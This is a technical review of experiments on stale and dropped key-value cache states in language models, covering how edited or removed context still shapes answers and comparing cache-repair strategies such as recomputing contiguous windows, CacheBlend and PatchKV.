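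Most of these tasks are synthetic, with a single field that decides the outcome and a rule that states exactly how. This makes it easy to trace the effect of one change, but gives the model an unusually clear conclusion to store. The samples are also small. The attention-head tests used 12 prompts per model, and the order-status tests on Gemma and Mistral used 18. Li is the sole author, and the experiments share templates and methods, so a design flaw could affect several controls at once.

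A more realistic test used a benchmark that simulates customer service for an online retailer. An agent with a stale cache acted on the outdated field and failed its task, while an agent with an appended correction succeeded. This supports the practical warning about stale caches but provides little evidence about which tokens hold the old decision.

### A number changed before its first digit

Li's edits change text well before the decision, so the model has many later positions where it can store a result. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) studies a case in which only one token separates the edit from its effect.

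Researchers asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it chose 17. Then they raised the activation of one neuron in an MLP near the top of the network, at the last position before the number. They removed the edit before the model processed its first digit. The model still wrote "1", but continued with "5" instead of "7".

Both runs process the same "1", and neither has an active edit at that point, so the difference has to come from the cache. The edited neuron is in layer 29, counting from zero, and acts after that layer's attention step, so it can change only the keys and values at its own position in layers 30 to 35. Huang and Liu confirmed that all other cached states were unchanged.

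They then swapped parts of the affected cache between the two runs and measured the model's preference for "7" over "5" as the second digit:

$$m = \log \frac{P(7)}{P(5)}$$

| Cached states at the edited position | $m$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All from the unedited run | 0.390 | 17 |
| Layers 32–33 from the edited run, the rest unedited | 0.104 | 17 |
| Layers 32–33 from the unedited run, the rest edited | 0.257 | 17 |
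| All from the edited run | −0.030 | 15 |

Layers 32 and 33 account for about 68 percent of the shift in either direction, but swapping them changes the answer only when the swap restores 17, because the edited run is so close to a tie. Counting only changed answers would therefore miss these layers' effect in the other direction.

Most of the effect in those layers came from the values. Replacing the values alone produced about 54 percent of the total shift, and replacing the keys alone produced about 14 percent. Of the heads they tested, one in layer 33 contributed the most. Replacing its output produced about 36 percent of the total shift. But replacing the outputs of the other 31 heads in that layer also brought back 17, so this head wasn't the only route.

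The states at the edited position had almost no direct effect in Li's main tests, but they account for all of the effect in Huang and Liu's. The results are compatible because the edits occur at different stages. Li changed a fact that the model had already used to reach a decision. Huang and Liu changed a state at which the model was already choosing its answer, before any later token existed that could hold a copy. Their edit is closer to inserting a false conclusion than to changing an order's status.

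Another of their experiments is closer to changing a source. They used conversations that already contained either the number 17 or 23, and replaced the cached states at that number with those from the other version. They then fixed the first digit of the new answer and measured how far the probabilities for the rest of it moved toward the other version's. The replacement produced 75 percent of the possible movement in one test and 90 percent in the other, so the states at the earlier number carried most of its influence. Nudging a later choice doesn't require a rule or a decision, which may be why so much of the number's effect comes directly from the source.

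Huang and Liu searched 18 prompts, and only one had an edit that changed the preferred number, from 17 to 15. Without the edit, the model's preference between 17 and 15 on this prompt was 0.39, on a log scale like that of $m$, compared with a median of 19.8 across all 18 prompts. On a new wording, a slightly stronger edit lowered $m$ only from 10.93 to 10.57, and the model still chose 17. They then tried 12 more wordings, but only one met their conditions for the test. On that wording, $m$ fell from 5.85 to 5.44, again without changing the answer.

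## An alias edited in a cached document

In Li's main tests, the cache holds the edited field, the customer's request and the final instructions, so the old decision could be stored in any of them. Mao and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by caching only a document and having the model process the question afresh each time. They compared rules for choosing which of the document's states to recompute after an edit.

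### One question, two kinds of edit

Each test document contains about 5,000 tokens of unrelated background paragraphs, with one invented record inserted about 30 percent of the way in. The record comes in two versions, shown here in simplified wording:

| | Direct edit | Derived edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | The value for X is 4471. | X uses alias A. A has value 4471. B has value 8730. |
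| What the editor changes | 4471 becomes 8730 | Alias A becomes alias B |
| Correct answer afterwards | 8730 | 8730 |
| Where the answer appears | In the edited words | In a row that the editor did not touch |

In the derived version, the edit leaves both rows of the lookup table unchanged and changes only which row applies to X. The old and new texts have the same number of tokens, so no later token moves.

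Every repair first recomputes the edited words, then recomputes $K$ later tokens through all layers and leaves the other states unchanged. The repairs differ only in how they choose those $K$ tokens. The main comparison uses $K = 32$.

Recovery is again scaled so that the stale cache scores 0 and a fresh prefill scores 1. It is calculated from $m$, the model's preference for the new answer over the old one. In an invented example, $m$ is −6 with the stale cache, 4 after a fresh prefill, and −0.7 after a repair, so recovery is (−0.7 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.53. The repair closes more than half of the gap, but $m$ is still negative, so the model still prefers the old answer, 4471. Mao and colleagues count an answer as changed only if the generated text contains the new value and not the old one.

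### Refreshing the edited words

In the direct condition, every rule for choosing the extra tokens recovered between 0.98 and 1.00 on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. Choosing them at random worked as well as any other rule, so refreshing the edited words must be enough.

A pointer scheme predicts this result for the restaurant stories, where the question leads the model to the first drink and the model reads whatever is now there. The result is also better than the 0.25 to 0.63 that Li measured for questions that nearly repeat the source. Li's stale cache probably included the question's own states, which would explain the difference.

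The rules give different results in the derived condition. One of them comes from *CacheBlend* (2024), which describes a system for joining passages that were cached separately. The system recomputes the tokens whose keys and values differ most from those a full recomputation would produce, and it estimates these differences from early layers. The last row of the table is only a diagnostic, because ranking tokens by transplant requires a correct cache.

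| 32 tokens recomputed after the edited words | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next 32 tokens | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| The nearest delimiters | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Most attention from the question | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Largest change in keys and values (*CacheBlend*'s rule) | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Largest effect when transplanted | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

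Recomputing the next 32 tokens changed the generated answer in 95 to 100 percent of cases. None of the four other usable rules changed the answer in more than 3 percent of cases. On Llama, choosing tokens by attention recovered 0.53 on average but changed only one answer in 34, much as in the invented example.

The near-zero result for random tokens implies that the models link X to 4471 while reading the table, then take this link from the stale rows when the question arrives. With the alias refreshed, the question can attend to "X uses alias B" and "B has value 8730". The text of both statements is up to date, but the models still answer 4471.

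That makes it a conclusion the models formed and stored before seeing any question. Llama-3.1-70B relied on the source much more when its profile was cached without the question, which suggested that stored conclusions are generally weaker in that layout. They are not weak here, perhaps because the alias and the table are enough to work out X's value. However, all three models are small, and Llama could solve only 34 of 75 derived items even after a fresh prefill. A model that finds two-step lookups easy might do more of the lookup when it reaches the question.

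### Why 32 tokens are enough

The winning window, 32 tokens, benefits from the test's layout. The span from the edited alias to the end of the record is typically 24 tokens for Llama and 28 for Qwen, so this window covers everything in the document that depends on the alias in any obvious way. With a window of 8, recovery is 0.11 on Llama and 0.01 on the other two models. With 64, it is about 1.00 on all three, including Mistral, which splits the same text into more tokens.

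Mao and colleagues therefore suggest recomputing up to the end of the edited block instead of a fixed number of tokens. They based this rule on the results and did not test it separately. It would be fast, though. On documents of about 5,000 tokens, repairing the alias and the next 32 tokens took 31 to 35 milliseconds, compared with 458 to 502 for a full prefill.

They also recommend making the repair after every such edit, because they could not predict which stale caches would do the most damage. An unrepaired cache gave a wrong answer in at least 98.8 percent of cases, but that figure is weak evidence about the later states, because the cached states for the edited words were also stale.

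### Transplanted states and recomputed states

The last row of the table looks odd. These tokens have the largest effect on the answer, yet recomputing them does much less than recomputing whatever happens to come next. As in the deadline example, a copied state brings with it what a correct run had read, whereas a recomputed state depends on the cache around it. With eight tokens per document, chosen by their effect when transplanted, recovery was:

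| What happens to the eight states | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a correct cache | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Recomputed in the stale cache | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Recomputing was worse on every one of the 167 documents.

Suppose that +1 stands for the new value and −1 for the old one. The state at a number in the table gives weight 0.2 to the alias, 0.7 to some token between the two, and 0.1 to tokens that say nothing about X. The possible outcomes are:

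| State at the number | Alias | Token between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Copied from a correct cache | +1 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Recomputed on its own | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Recomputed after the token between | +1 | +1 | +0.9 |

When the number's state is recomputed on its own, it still depends on the stale token between the alias and the number. Its recovery is (−0.5 + 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.22, even though the alias is correct and the model has run the number through every layer again.

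Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, put a limit on this kind of error. If the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ stay the same, the output of an attention head at a recomputed position $i$ satisfies

$$\lVert o_i - o_i^{\star} \rVert \le \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert v_j - v_j^{\star} \rVert$$

where the star marks the values after a full recomputation. In the example, only the token between is wrong. It is off by 2 and has weight 0.7, which gives a limit of 1.4, exactly the distance from −0.5 to +0.9. (The full version has a further term, because stale keys also change the weights.)

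An unbroken window avoids the problem. The states before the edit are correct because tokens don't attend to later ones, and the states of the edited words are freshly computed. The first token after the edit therefore attends only to correct states, so its own state is correct too. The same holds for each later token in the window. Apart from rounding, each state matches what a fresh prefill would give, so copying and recomputing should have the same effect. Mao and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.02.

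### Whether delimiters hold the conclusion

Delimiters did poorly in this comparison, while Li found stored conclusions mainly at punctuation and instruction tokens. Differences in how the experiments used the states explain most of the apparent conflict. Li copied eight states from a correct cache and recovered about three quarters of the decision. Mao and colleagues recovered even more with eight copied states, so both experiments support the view that a few positions carry most of the effect.

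They do differ on which positions these are. In the alias test, the delimiter rule missed ordinary words and numbers that had most of the effect. This is probably because the tasks differ. X's value is a number in a table, and the link to X can be stored right there, whereas a refund decision follows from a whole rule and is available only once the rule has ended. So the alias test is good evidence against using delimiters as a general guide to repair. It is weak evidence against Li's account of the support-agent prompts, because the delimiter rule recomputed the delimiters nearest the edit, whatever their effect.

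It is harder to explain why Li restored full accuracy on Qwen3-8B by recomputing about four selected positions, when recomputing eight recovered only 0.01 on the same model in the alias test. Li's selection may have included instruction tokens near the answer, where the model can apply the rule again. But the alias test always has a fresh question, and the models still use the stale rows. It may be easier for them to reapply a written rule than to follow an alias again.

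### Moving the table away

Mao and colleagues also put the lookup table in a separate, later document and left the alias where it was. With the table 250 tokens away, the 32 tokens after the alias no longer reach it, and recovery falls to 0.09 on Llama and 0.01 on both Qwen and Mistral.

A window placed directly on the table does better, recovering 0.90 on Qwen, 0.64 on Mistral and 0.43 on Llama. Here the recomputed rows can read the refreshed alias, but they also read the 250 tokens of stale text in between. Qwen apparently takes the alias mostly from the source, while Llama takes more of it from the intermediate states, even though the text there has nothing to do with X. Moving the table 1,500 tokens away hardly changes the results for Qwen (0.89) and Mistral (0.60), so the amount of stale text matters little for these two models.

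The Llama figure is the least certain because Llama solved only about a third of the items at 250 tokens. Recomputing the whole stretch from alias to table should work on all three models, by the same argument as for the short window, but it gives up much of the saving.

### Repairing several passages at once

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the title of the alias paper, *Contiguity, Not Importance*, is too strong. Their documents contain two facts under the same key, and the model must list the values for that key, so deleting one fact changes the list. After the deletion, they recomputed 2 percent of the text that came after the deleted fact. They chose which tokens to recompute in three ways, all based on the same relevance scores, which measure how closely each token matches the words of the question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct lists in 96 cases.

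| Tokens recomputed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.5-Air | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant single tokens | 7 | 90 | 44 | 7 | 83 |
| Most relevant single window | 75 | 84 | 90 | 66 | 73 |
| Several relevant passages | 90 | 96 | 100 | 91 | 98 |

Recomputing whole passages works best on all five models, which supports the idea that states need repaired neighbours. But on two models, scattered tokens beat a single window. Relevance also matters, because only 2 percent of the lists were correct on Qwen3-8B when the passages were chosen at random. Scattered tokens can do well on that model if they are chosen with better scores. When Yu and colleagues ranked single tokens by the attention they received from the question, 77 percent of the lists were correct.

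The same kind of ranking failed on Qwen3-8B in the alias test. This may be partly because the surviving fact in the deletion test is self-contained, with its key and value side by side. The tokens with the most attention in that test are probably close together, and they don't have to pick up new information from an edit elsewhere.

### Correct positions and stale content

Deleting or shortening text also moves everything after it. If an agent replaces a 300-token search result with a 50-token summary, each later token moves forward by 250 places, and its cached key is wrong for its new position. A system can correct that exactly. In most current models the key at position $p_i$ is

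$$K_i = R(p_i)\, W_K h_i$$

where $R(p_i)$ is a rotation that depends only on the position. To move the key to a new position $p_i'$, the system undoes the old rotation and applies the new one:

$$R(p_i')\, R(p_i)^{-1} K_i = R(p_i')\, W_K h_i$$

Correcting the key's rotation does not change the hidden state $h_i$. If the model computed $h_i$ with the long search result in context, the corrected key still reflects that result. The value vector, $W_V h_i$, has no rotation to correct.

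In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much error remains in three models with 9 to 70 billion parameters. They compared stale keys and values with those from a full prefill of the edited text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The table gives the range of the medians.

| Stale states compared with correct ones | Just after the edit | At the end of the text |
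|---|---|---|
| Keys, positions corrected | 0.90–0.94 | 0.994–0.997 |
| Values | 0.68–0.75 | 0.97–0.99 |

The cached content is most out of date near the edit and much closer to correct far from it. The similarity rises with distance at a rate that varies by model.

Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler (2026), in *Leyline*, deliberately accept the remaining error. Their system cuts text out of a cache and corrects the later positions, and they describe its guarantee as "positional, not informational". When the agent must forget something, such as private data or a faulty tool result, the system runs a new prefill instead.

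Whether position correction alone is enough depends on how the edit affects the answer. In the deletion test, where the deleted fact was part of the answer, position correction alone produced correct lists 0 percent of the time for Qwen3-8B and 1 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen3-235B got 69 percent right, so larger models may do better, although GLM-4.5-Air, with more than 100 billion parameters, got only 11 percent.

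The loss was small when Yu and colleagues deleted a passage irrelevant to an ordinary reading question. Llama-3.3-70B answered 54.7 percent of these questions correctly with positions corrected, compared with 57.0 percent after a full prefill. *Let the Code LLM Edit Itself When You Edit the Code* (2024) likewise reports good performance from correcting positions alone after light edits to programs. It finds that these edits have relatively little effect on the meaning of later code.

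### How a small drift can leave a wrong answer

A similarity of 0.99 looks harmless, but it covers everything a vector contains, and an answer may depend on a small part of it. Take a value vector with three numbers, the first for general content and the other two for the old and the new answer:

$$v_{\text{stale}} = (10, 1, 0), \qquad v_{\text{fresh}} = (10, 0, 1)$$

The stale and fresh vectors have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, but the stale vector supports only the old answer and the fresh one supports only the new answer. A later head that ignores the first number in each vector would get opposite results from them.

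A median over thousands of tokens can also obscure the few that matter. When the lookup table is 250 tokens away, most of the tokens in between should change little, but the answer depends on the table's rows. Yang and colleagues tested this by repairing the states near an edit, then adding a few more blocks of text to the repair. Adding the blocks with the highest attention, which were mostly far from the edit, raised the share of continuations that exactly matched a full prefill's from 81 to 95 percent on Qwen3-32B, from 86 to 97 on GLM-4-9B and from 87 to 97 on Llama-3.3-70B. Adding the same number of random, nearby or low-attention blocks had no consistent effect.

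They call this an "exact-state" test, so they appear to have copied the added blocks from a correct run. Recomputing the same blocks might achieve less, as it did for scattered tokens in the alias test. Their complete system instead recomputes a stretch after the edit, plus the 1.5 percent of later tokens with the highest attention, rounded up to blocks of 32. Adding the high-attention blocks improved the overlap between generated and correct answers (F1) by an average of 3.5 points out of 100. The blocks are small unbroken windows, which may help them avoid some of the trouble with single tokens.

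The pattern of drift also suggests why *CacheBlend*'s rule does badly after an edit. The rule ranks states by how much they change, so it tends to favour those close to the edit, which change most whether or not the answer depends on them. It is better suited to its original purpose, combining separate caches of unchanged passages. There, a large difference indicates that a token needed information from the other passage, and the states of neighbouring tokens lack context but don't contain an outdated fact.

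The 32 tokens in the alias test were also far fewer than the 10 to 20 percent that *CacheBlend* recommends. But recomputing a larger share doesn't reliably help. On Qwen3-8B, Yu and colleagues got 23 percent of the lists right when they recomputed 20 percent of the later text using a version of this rule, and 53 percent right when they recomputed 40 percent.

Stale states sometimes help. Some of Yang and colleagues' edits replaced a passage with a summary. On one set of questions, GLM-4-9B scored 9 points higher with their partial repair than when they recomputed everything after the edit. They suggest that the states they kept, which the model had computed from the full passage, preserved details that the summary left out. They did not check whether the additional correct answers relied on those details.

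## An answer that follows an observation no longer available

In the alias test, the edited document stayed in the cache with some of its states out of date. Some agent software instead drops the source to save memory but keeps the later states. If two tasks drop the same part at different points, the serving system in *Cache Engineering for Agents* stores separate states for the text that follows, even where that text is identical.

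Cai and Cai tested whether the dropped text can still affect the answer, using unmodified open-weight models. They gave a model a log of 24 events about registers, named slots that each hold a state. One event records that register S is ONLINE, and a later one contains only "M mirrors S". They dropped the cached states of the first event and kept those of the second before giving the model the question, which asked for the state of M.

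They also kept a decoy, an earlier event that gives the value of an unrelated register. Without a decoy, the model often produced no usable answer.

A model that only followed pointers would fail here, because "M mirrors S" would lead it to register S, and the cache no longer contains the event that gives S's state. The decoy can't contain that state either, because the model read it before the event about S. So if the answer depends on the dropped event, the information must be in the cached states of "M mirrors S".

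### The donor pair

A correct answer doesn't establish that the model followed an observation no longer available, since it could guess between two states or pick whichever one the decoy doesn't show. Cai and Cai therefore run two versions of each log, changing only the event that they will drop. They call the two versions a donor pair.

| | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped event | S is ONLINE | S is OFFLINE |
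| Kept event | M mirrors S | M mirrors S |
| Answers if the kept states hold nothing about S | The same in both | The same in both |
| Answers if they hold S's state and the model uses it | ONLINE | OFFLINE |

The kept words and their positions are the same in both logs, and the model always picks its most likely next token, so any difference between its answers must come from the cached states. As a check, the researchers gave the model the kept events as fresh text, and the output was identical in all 128 pairs.

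On Qwen3-8B, the two answers differed in 99 pairs. They followed the dropped event in all 99 and its opposite in none. If the direction were random, the chance of such a one-sided split would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{99} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-30}$$

The ratio of 99 to 0 gives only the direction of the effect, because it leaves out every pair in which the model gave the same answer twice. A replication with 256 pairs shows how common the effect is: the output differed in 131 of them, about half. In 130 of those, the answers followed the dropped event, and in the remaining one the model gave a usable answer for only one of the two logs. In the other 125 pairs the model gave the same answer twice, so it was right for exactly one of the two logs. Overall, about 75 percent of the answers were correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

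The kept event is therefore a poor substitute for the source. In another run, Qwen3-8B got both logs of a pair right 92 percent of the time with all 24 events in the cache, but 40 percent of the time with only the decoy and the mirroring event.

The kept states preserve mostly the meaning of the dropped word. Cai and Cai also built pairs from other words, such as RUNNING and HALTED. When the two words had opposite meanings, the answers followed the dropped event 56 to 0 on Qwen3-8B, 45 to 0 on Ministral-3-8B and 38 to 0 on Gemma-4-12B. When the words were synonyms, such as RUNNING and ONLINE, Qwen3-8B never reproduced the dropped event's exact word. Gemma-4-12B did so in 52 pairs, and no pairs went the other way, so its kept states apparently hold more of the original wording.

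### A state the model holds but does not report

The kept event can express the same relation in many ways, and the wording greatly affects how often the model answers correctly. Cai and Cai tried 16 wordings. On Qwen3-8B, one that they label "consist" led to the right answer 94 percent of the time, while one labelled "write" did so 52 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The model interpreted both wordings correctly when the source was visible. The gap remained when Cai and Cai gave all wordings the same background and padded them to the same length. No wording did well on all three models tested.

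A bad wording could prevent the model from storing the state or from reporting a state it has stored. A probe on the kept mirroring event should be able to distinguish these cases, but not when the log contains only one source. In that setup on Qwen3-8B, the probe also read the state with 69 to 86 percent accuracy from the event just before the mirroring one. Information about the source had spread to later events, so finding it in the mirroring event is weak evidence about the effect of the wording.

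In the better test, the log contains two sources with opposite states, and the kept event names one of them, chosen at random. The probe has to predict the state of the named source.

| First source | Second source | Kept event names | Correct state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINE | OFFLINE | First | ONLINE |
| ONLINE | OFFLINE | Second | OFFLINE |
| OFFLINE | ONLINE | First | OFFLINE |
| OFFLINE | ONLINE | Second | ONLINE |

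This is an exclusive-or. Let $a = 1$ if the first source is online and $b = 1$ if the kept event names the second source. The correct state is ONLINE when exactly one of the two is 1. Knowing only $a$ or only $b$ is useless, and a linear probe can't combine them by itself. Such a probe computes $s(a,b) = w_a a + w_b b + c$ and predicts ONLINE when $s$ is positive. It would need $s(1,0)$ and $s(0,1)$ to be positive and $s(0,0)$ and $s(1,1)$ to be negative, but

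$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = w_a + w_b + 2c = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$$

and the same sum can't be both positive and negative. If a linear probe succeeds anyway, the model must already have combined the name with the states. The event just before the kept one is a natural control, because the model had read both sources by then but not the name.

The probe read the correct state from the kept event with 99 to 100 percent accuracy for every wording, on all three models and on the larger Qwen3-32B. On the control event, its accuracy was 48 to 63 percent. The accuracy of the models' written answers still varied with the wording, from 42 to 75 percent on Qwen3-8B.

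So the wording affects whether the model reports the state but has almost no effect on whether the state is present. A probe could read the state with at least 92 percent accuracy even at the position where the model answers. Karim and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-3B. Part of the problem is letting the model write freely. When Cai and Cai instead compared the scores of the two state words, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3-32B separated the states well under every wording.

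*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a related pattern, found by exchanging hidden states between base models and their post-trained versions halfway up the network. Exchanging the states at the text's positions transferred little of the difference in their answers, while exchanging those at the positions after the text, including the question's, transferred much or all of it. There, too, most of the variation seems to come from how the model uses the text when it processes the question.

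The model may have computed the state only as a side effect of its nonlinear steps, which combine many features in a large network. But the donor pairs show that it can use the state, at least with favourable wording.

### Two states, four states and three digits

The model could report only very simple values from the kept event. The first two columns of numbers below are for Qwen3-8B with the source dropped. The last column shows the range of probe accuracy across the three models on a separate set of items.

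| Value in the dropped event | Right answers | Guessing | Probe on the kept event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two states | 93.4% | 50% | about 100% |
| One of four | 22.3% | 25% | about 100% |
| One of eight | 15.6% | 12.5% | 99–100% |
| Three-digit number | 0 of 192 | about 0.1% | 45–76% for the first digit |

The separate items were harder for Qwen3-8B, which answered only 59 percent of their two-state questions correctly. The probe results therefore show what the kept states can contain, but the gap between those results and the model's answers is only approximate.

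The 93.4 percent could partly reflect elimination, with the model picking whichever state the decoy doesn't show. Cai and Cai checked this in another set of items. When the decoy showed the correct state, the model was right in 106 of 132 cases, and when it showed the other state, the model was right in 123 of 124. If the model recalls the state with probability $r$ and otherwise names the opposite of the decoy, it should be right with probability $r$ in the first group and always in the second. The first group's result gives $r \approx 0.80$, so most of the correct answers come from the carried state.

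The researchers also split the four-way choice into two yes-or-no questions, which together identify the value, and asked each with neutral answer words. Qwen3-8B did no better on either question than it would have by always giving the same answer, so the difficulty of expressing a four-way choice does not alone explain its failure.

A probe could tell whether the dropped number was above 500 with 93 to 97 percent accuracy, but the models answered that question correctly only 42 to 59 percent of the time. The number was even easier to read from an unrelated event placed where the mirroring event would have been, where the probe found the first digit 96 to 98 percent of the time. The models evidently don't store the value specifically in the event that refers to it.

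This limit is compatible with the influence of stale states in the alias test, where they only had to hold which of two table rows applied, not the four-digit number. Most of the decisions in Li's work were also choices between two actions.

### Why the first mirroring event holds the state

Later events can refer to a register that already mirrors another. Cai and Cai extended the log into a chain in which M1 mirrors S, M2 mirrors M1, and T mirrors M2. They call the first link the root and the later ones edges. They removed the event that gives the state of S and tested different parts of the chain with Qwen3-8B.

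| Events kept | Right answers |
|---|---|
| M1 mirrors S | 69.9% |
| M2 mirrors M1 | 46.5% |
| T mirrors M2 | 48.4% |
| Both edges | 46.5% |
| The root and both edges | 70.7% |

Always giving the same answer would have scored 53.9 percent on these items, so the edges alone contributed nothing measurable. If every link had fetched the state and stored it again, the last link alone would have been enough.

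According to Cai and Cai, the model traces the chain back through the text and takes the value from the root. On this account, the root is a hidden copy made when the model followed the reference to S, while an edge more closely resembles the pointers in the stories about characters' beliefs. Gemma-4-12B shows the combination most clearly. When asked about a register at the end of a two-link chain, it followed the dropped event 41 to 0 with the root in the cache, but only 2 to 0 with the edge alone.

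A likely reason for the difference is that the root refers to a register whose state is written out, so the root can retrieve it in one step of attention. An edge refers to a register whose state exists only in the root's hidden states, starting at the layer where the root receives it. The edge would have to retrieve it in a higher layer, and nothing in the log requires that until a question arrives. No experiment tests this explanation. The pattern also has exceptions. On Ministral-3-8B, an edge alone followed the dropped event 33 times and its opposite 16 times.

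The root is also closer to the source, which could have explained its advantage. But when the researchers put the root and an edge in adjacent places, Qwen3-8B still got both logs of a pair right 33 percent of the time with the root, compared with 11 percent with the edge. The rates had been 40 and 14 percent when the two were further apart.

This creates a problem for any system that uses the text of cached events to choose which ones to keep. BM25, a standard method for ranking documents by keywords, gives "A mirrors B" and "B mirrors A" the same score because they contain the same words. With ties going to the more recent event, BM25 ranked the edge above the root in all 200 tests.

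Keeping more events can also weaken the effect. On Qwen3-8B, changing the dropped event shifted the share of ONLINE answers by 34 percentage points when only the decoy and the root were in the cache. The shift fell to 14 points when Cai and Cai added an unrelated event, which also moved the question further from the root.

### Events written to carry a value, and ordinary conversation

An agent could deliberately write an event that preserves a value. Cai and Cai inserted such an event after the source in 192 donor pairs per version, dropped the source, and measured the percentage of pairs that followed it. The percentages include pairs whose answers did not change.

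| Inserted event | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing mention of the register | 6% | 98% | 0% |
| Reference that ties the event to the register | 9% | 99% | 0% |
| Structured instruction to compute the result | 23% | 99% | 3% |
| Plain instruction to compute the result | 51% | 98% | 2% |
| The value in words | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The plain instruction, "determine the verdict now and record it here", doesn't name the verdict, but it raised the rate on Qwen3-8B from 6 to 51 percent. The model can't change the words of the event it is reading, so it could record the verdict only in its hidden states. Gemma-4-12B didn't need the instruction, and Ministral-3-8B mostly deliberated at length without answering. Only the written copy worked on all three models, and the researchers recommend it as the fallback.

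The effect nearly disappears in ordinary conversation, which doesn't contain such instructions. Cai and Cai used two collections of long dialogues, LoCoMo and REALTALK. They kept late turns that mention a question's topic without stating its answer, and compared the states of those turns from the full conversation with states computed from the same turns in isolation. If hidden copies mattered, the states from the full conversation should have improved accuracy. On Qwen3-8B they lowered it by about 4 points in both collections, which is within the margin of error. On Gemma-4-12B the difference in LoCoMo was about 1 point, small enough for the two kinds of states to count as equivalent under their criterion.

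A standard search system then chose the turns, after every turn that stated the answer had been removed. Over 1,269 questions from ten LoCoMo conversations, the states from the full conversation again did slightly worse, by 1.7 points, but this difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. When the researchers inserted a turn that pointed directly to the answer, the dropped information raised the probability of the right answer by only 1.8 points, and in most cases it had no effect. The test on search results rules out a large benefit but not a small one, because it would have detected a 5-point effect about 86 percent of the time but a 2-point effect only 24 percent of the time.

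Altering one fact early in a conversation changed the keys and values of every later turn, by 6.6 percent on average. But turns that shared words with the question changed slightly less than other turns, so the change was spread out and had little to do with content. Looking up S helps a model process "M mirrors S", but looking up a particular fact seldom helps it process a remark that merely touches on a topic.

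### Agents that lose a search result

The most realistic test used 247 runs in which Qwen3-8B answered questions by searching for documents and taking notes. Cai and Cai dropped the cached states of the search result in which the answer first appeared. In 242 of the runs, the model still preferred the right answer to a similar wrong one.

The donor method gives no evidence that hidden copies explain this behaviour, though it looks like a strong case for them. The researchers processed the same runs again with a different value in the search result and every later word unchanged. After they dropped the search result, the model still favoured the original answer in all 242 runs. If hidden copies of the search result had determined the answer, at least some runs should have switched to the new value. In 232 runs, the original answer was still written elsewhere, in the agent's notes, its final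 answer or another search result. In the other ten, the model may have relied on what it learned in training, since the questions concern facts from Wikipedia.

Hidden copies had a small effect. They raised the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.35 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 4. Keeping the search result itself raised the log-odds by 32.3, which multiplies the odds by about a hundred trillion.

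The agents were much more vulnerable when a follow-up question concerned something they had read but not written down. Dropping the retrieved documents then lowered the log-odds by 22, while dropping any other part of the run barely lowered them. Cai and Cai also tested keeping only the states of the agent's final answer. These were enough to answer every follow-up question about facts stated in that answer, but only 39 percent of questions about facts it left out. When the agent searched again, it answered 97 percent of the questions about omitted facts correctly.

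Memory managers often keep the tokens that have received the most attention so far. In these runs, that rule worked for facts the agent had already written down and did no better than chance for facts it hadn't. The agent had attended to what it was about to write, so the rule kept the passages that were least necessary to keep, since the agent already had a copy of their facts. Attention from the follow-up question would have picked out the right passages, but a system has to decide what to drop before that question arrives.

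A source may therefore still have been necessary even if dropping it doesn't reduce accuracy. In the register logs, a hidden copy often replaces the source, while in the agent runs a written copy usually does, and the next question may be about something that nobody copied. The agent runs used one model and short searches, with a median of two steps, so longer tasks could turn out differently.

### Derived verdicts

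In the register results, the dropped event names the state. Cai and Cai also tested verdicts that the model has to work out, such as whether a sensor reading is above a threshold. With the source dropped, Qwen3-8B was right in only 54.2 percent of cases, which is not clearly better than guessing. This appears to contradict Li, who found that stored conclusions drove decisions almost completely in models including Qwen3-8B.

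The most important difference is probably when the model receives the question. In Li's account-role prompt, the model reads the request while it is still filling the cache. Cai and Cai add the question after they have dropped the source, so the model has no particular reason to compare the reading with the threshold in advance.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) measures how the order of the passage and the answer options affects accuracy on multiple-choice questions. When the options came before the passage, replacing their hidden states with ones computed after the passage raised accuracy by 6 points. A state computed before a question likewise can't reflect that question, so it can hold the right answer only if the earlier text already led the model to compute it.

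One of Li's own tests supports this. It used a user profile in which one line names the setting that governs a request and another gives that setting's value. When Llama-3.1-8B processed the two lines in separate blocks, the second without access to the first, its decisions matched those from a full prefill 46 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when the lines shared a block. Splitting two unrelated facts lowered the match rate by only 4 points.

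The share of right answers after the drop rose from 54.2 to 70.3 percent when a note asked for the verdict while the source was still in view, which also suggests that timing matters. But timing can't be the whole explanation. In the alias test, the models also read the document before they had a question, yet they still stored which row of the table applied to X. That link may be easier to form because, like "M mirrors S", it only requires following a reference.

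Another difference between the two experiments is that Li left every later state in the cache, whereas Cai and Cai kept only a few events. If the model had stored a verdict elsewhere in the log, Cai and Cai would have discarded it along with the source.

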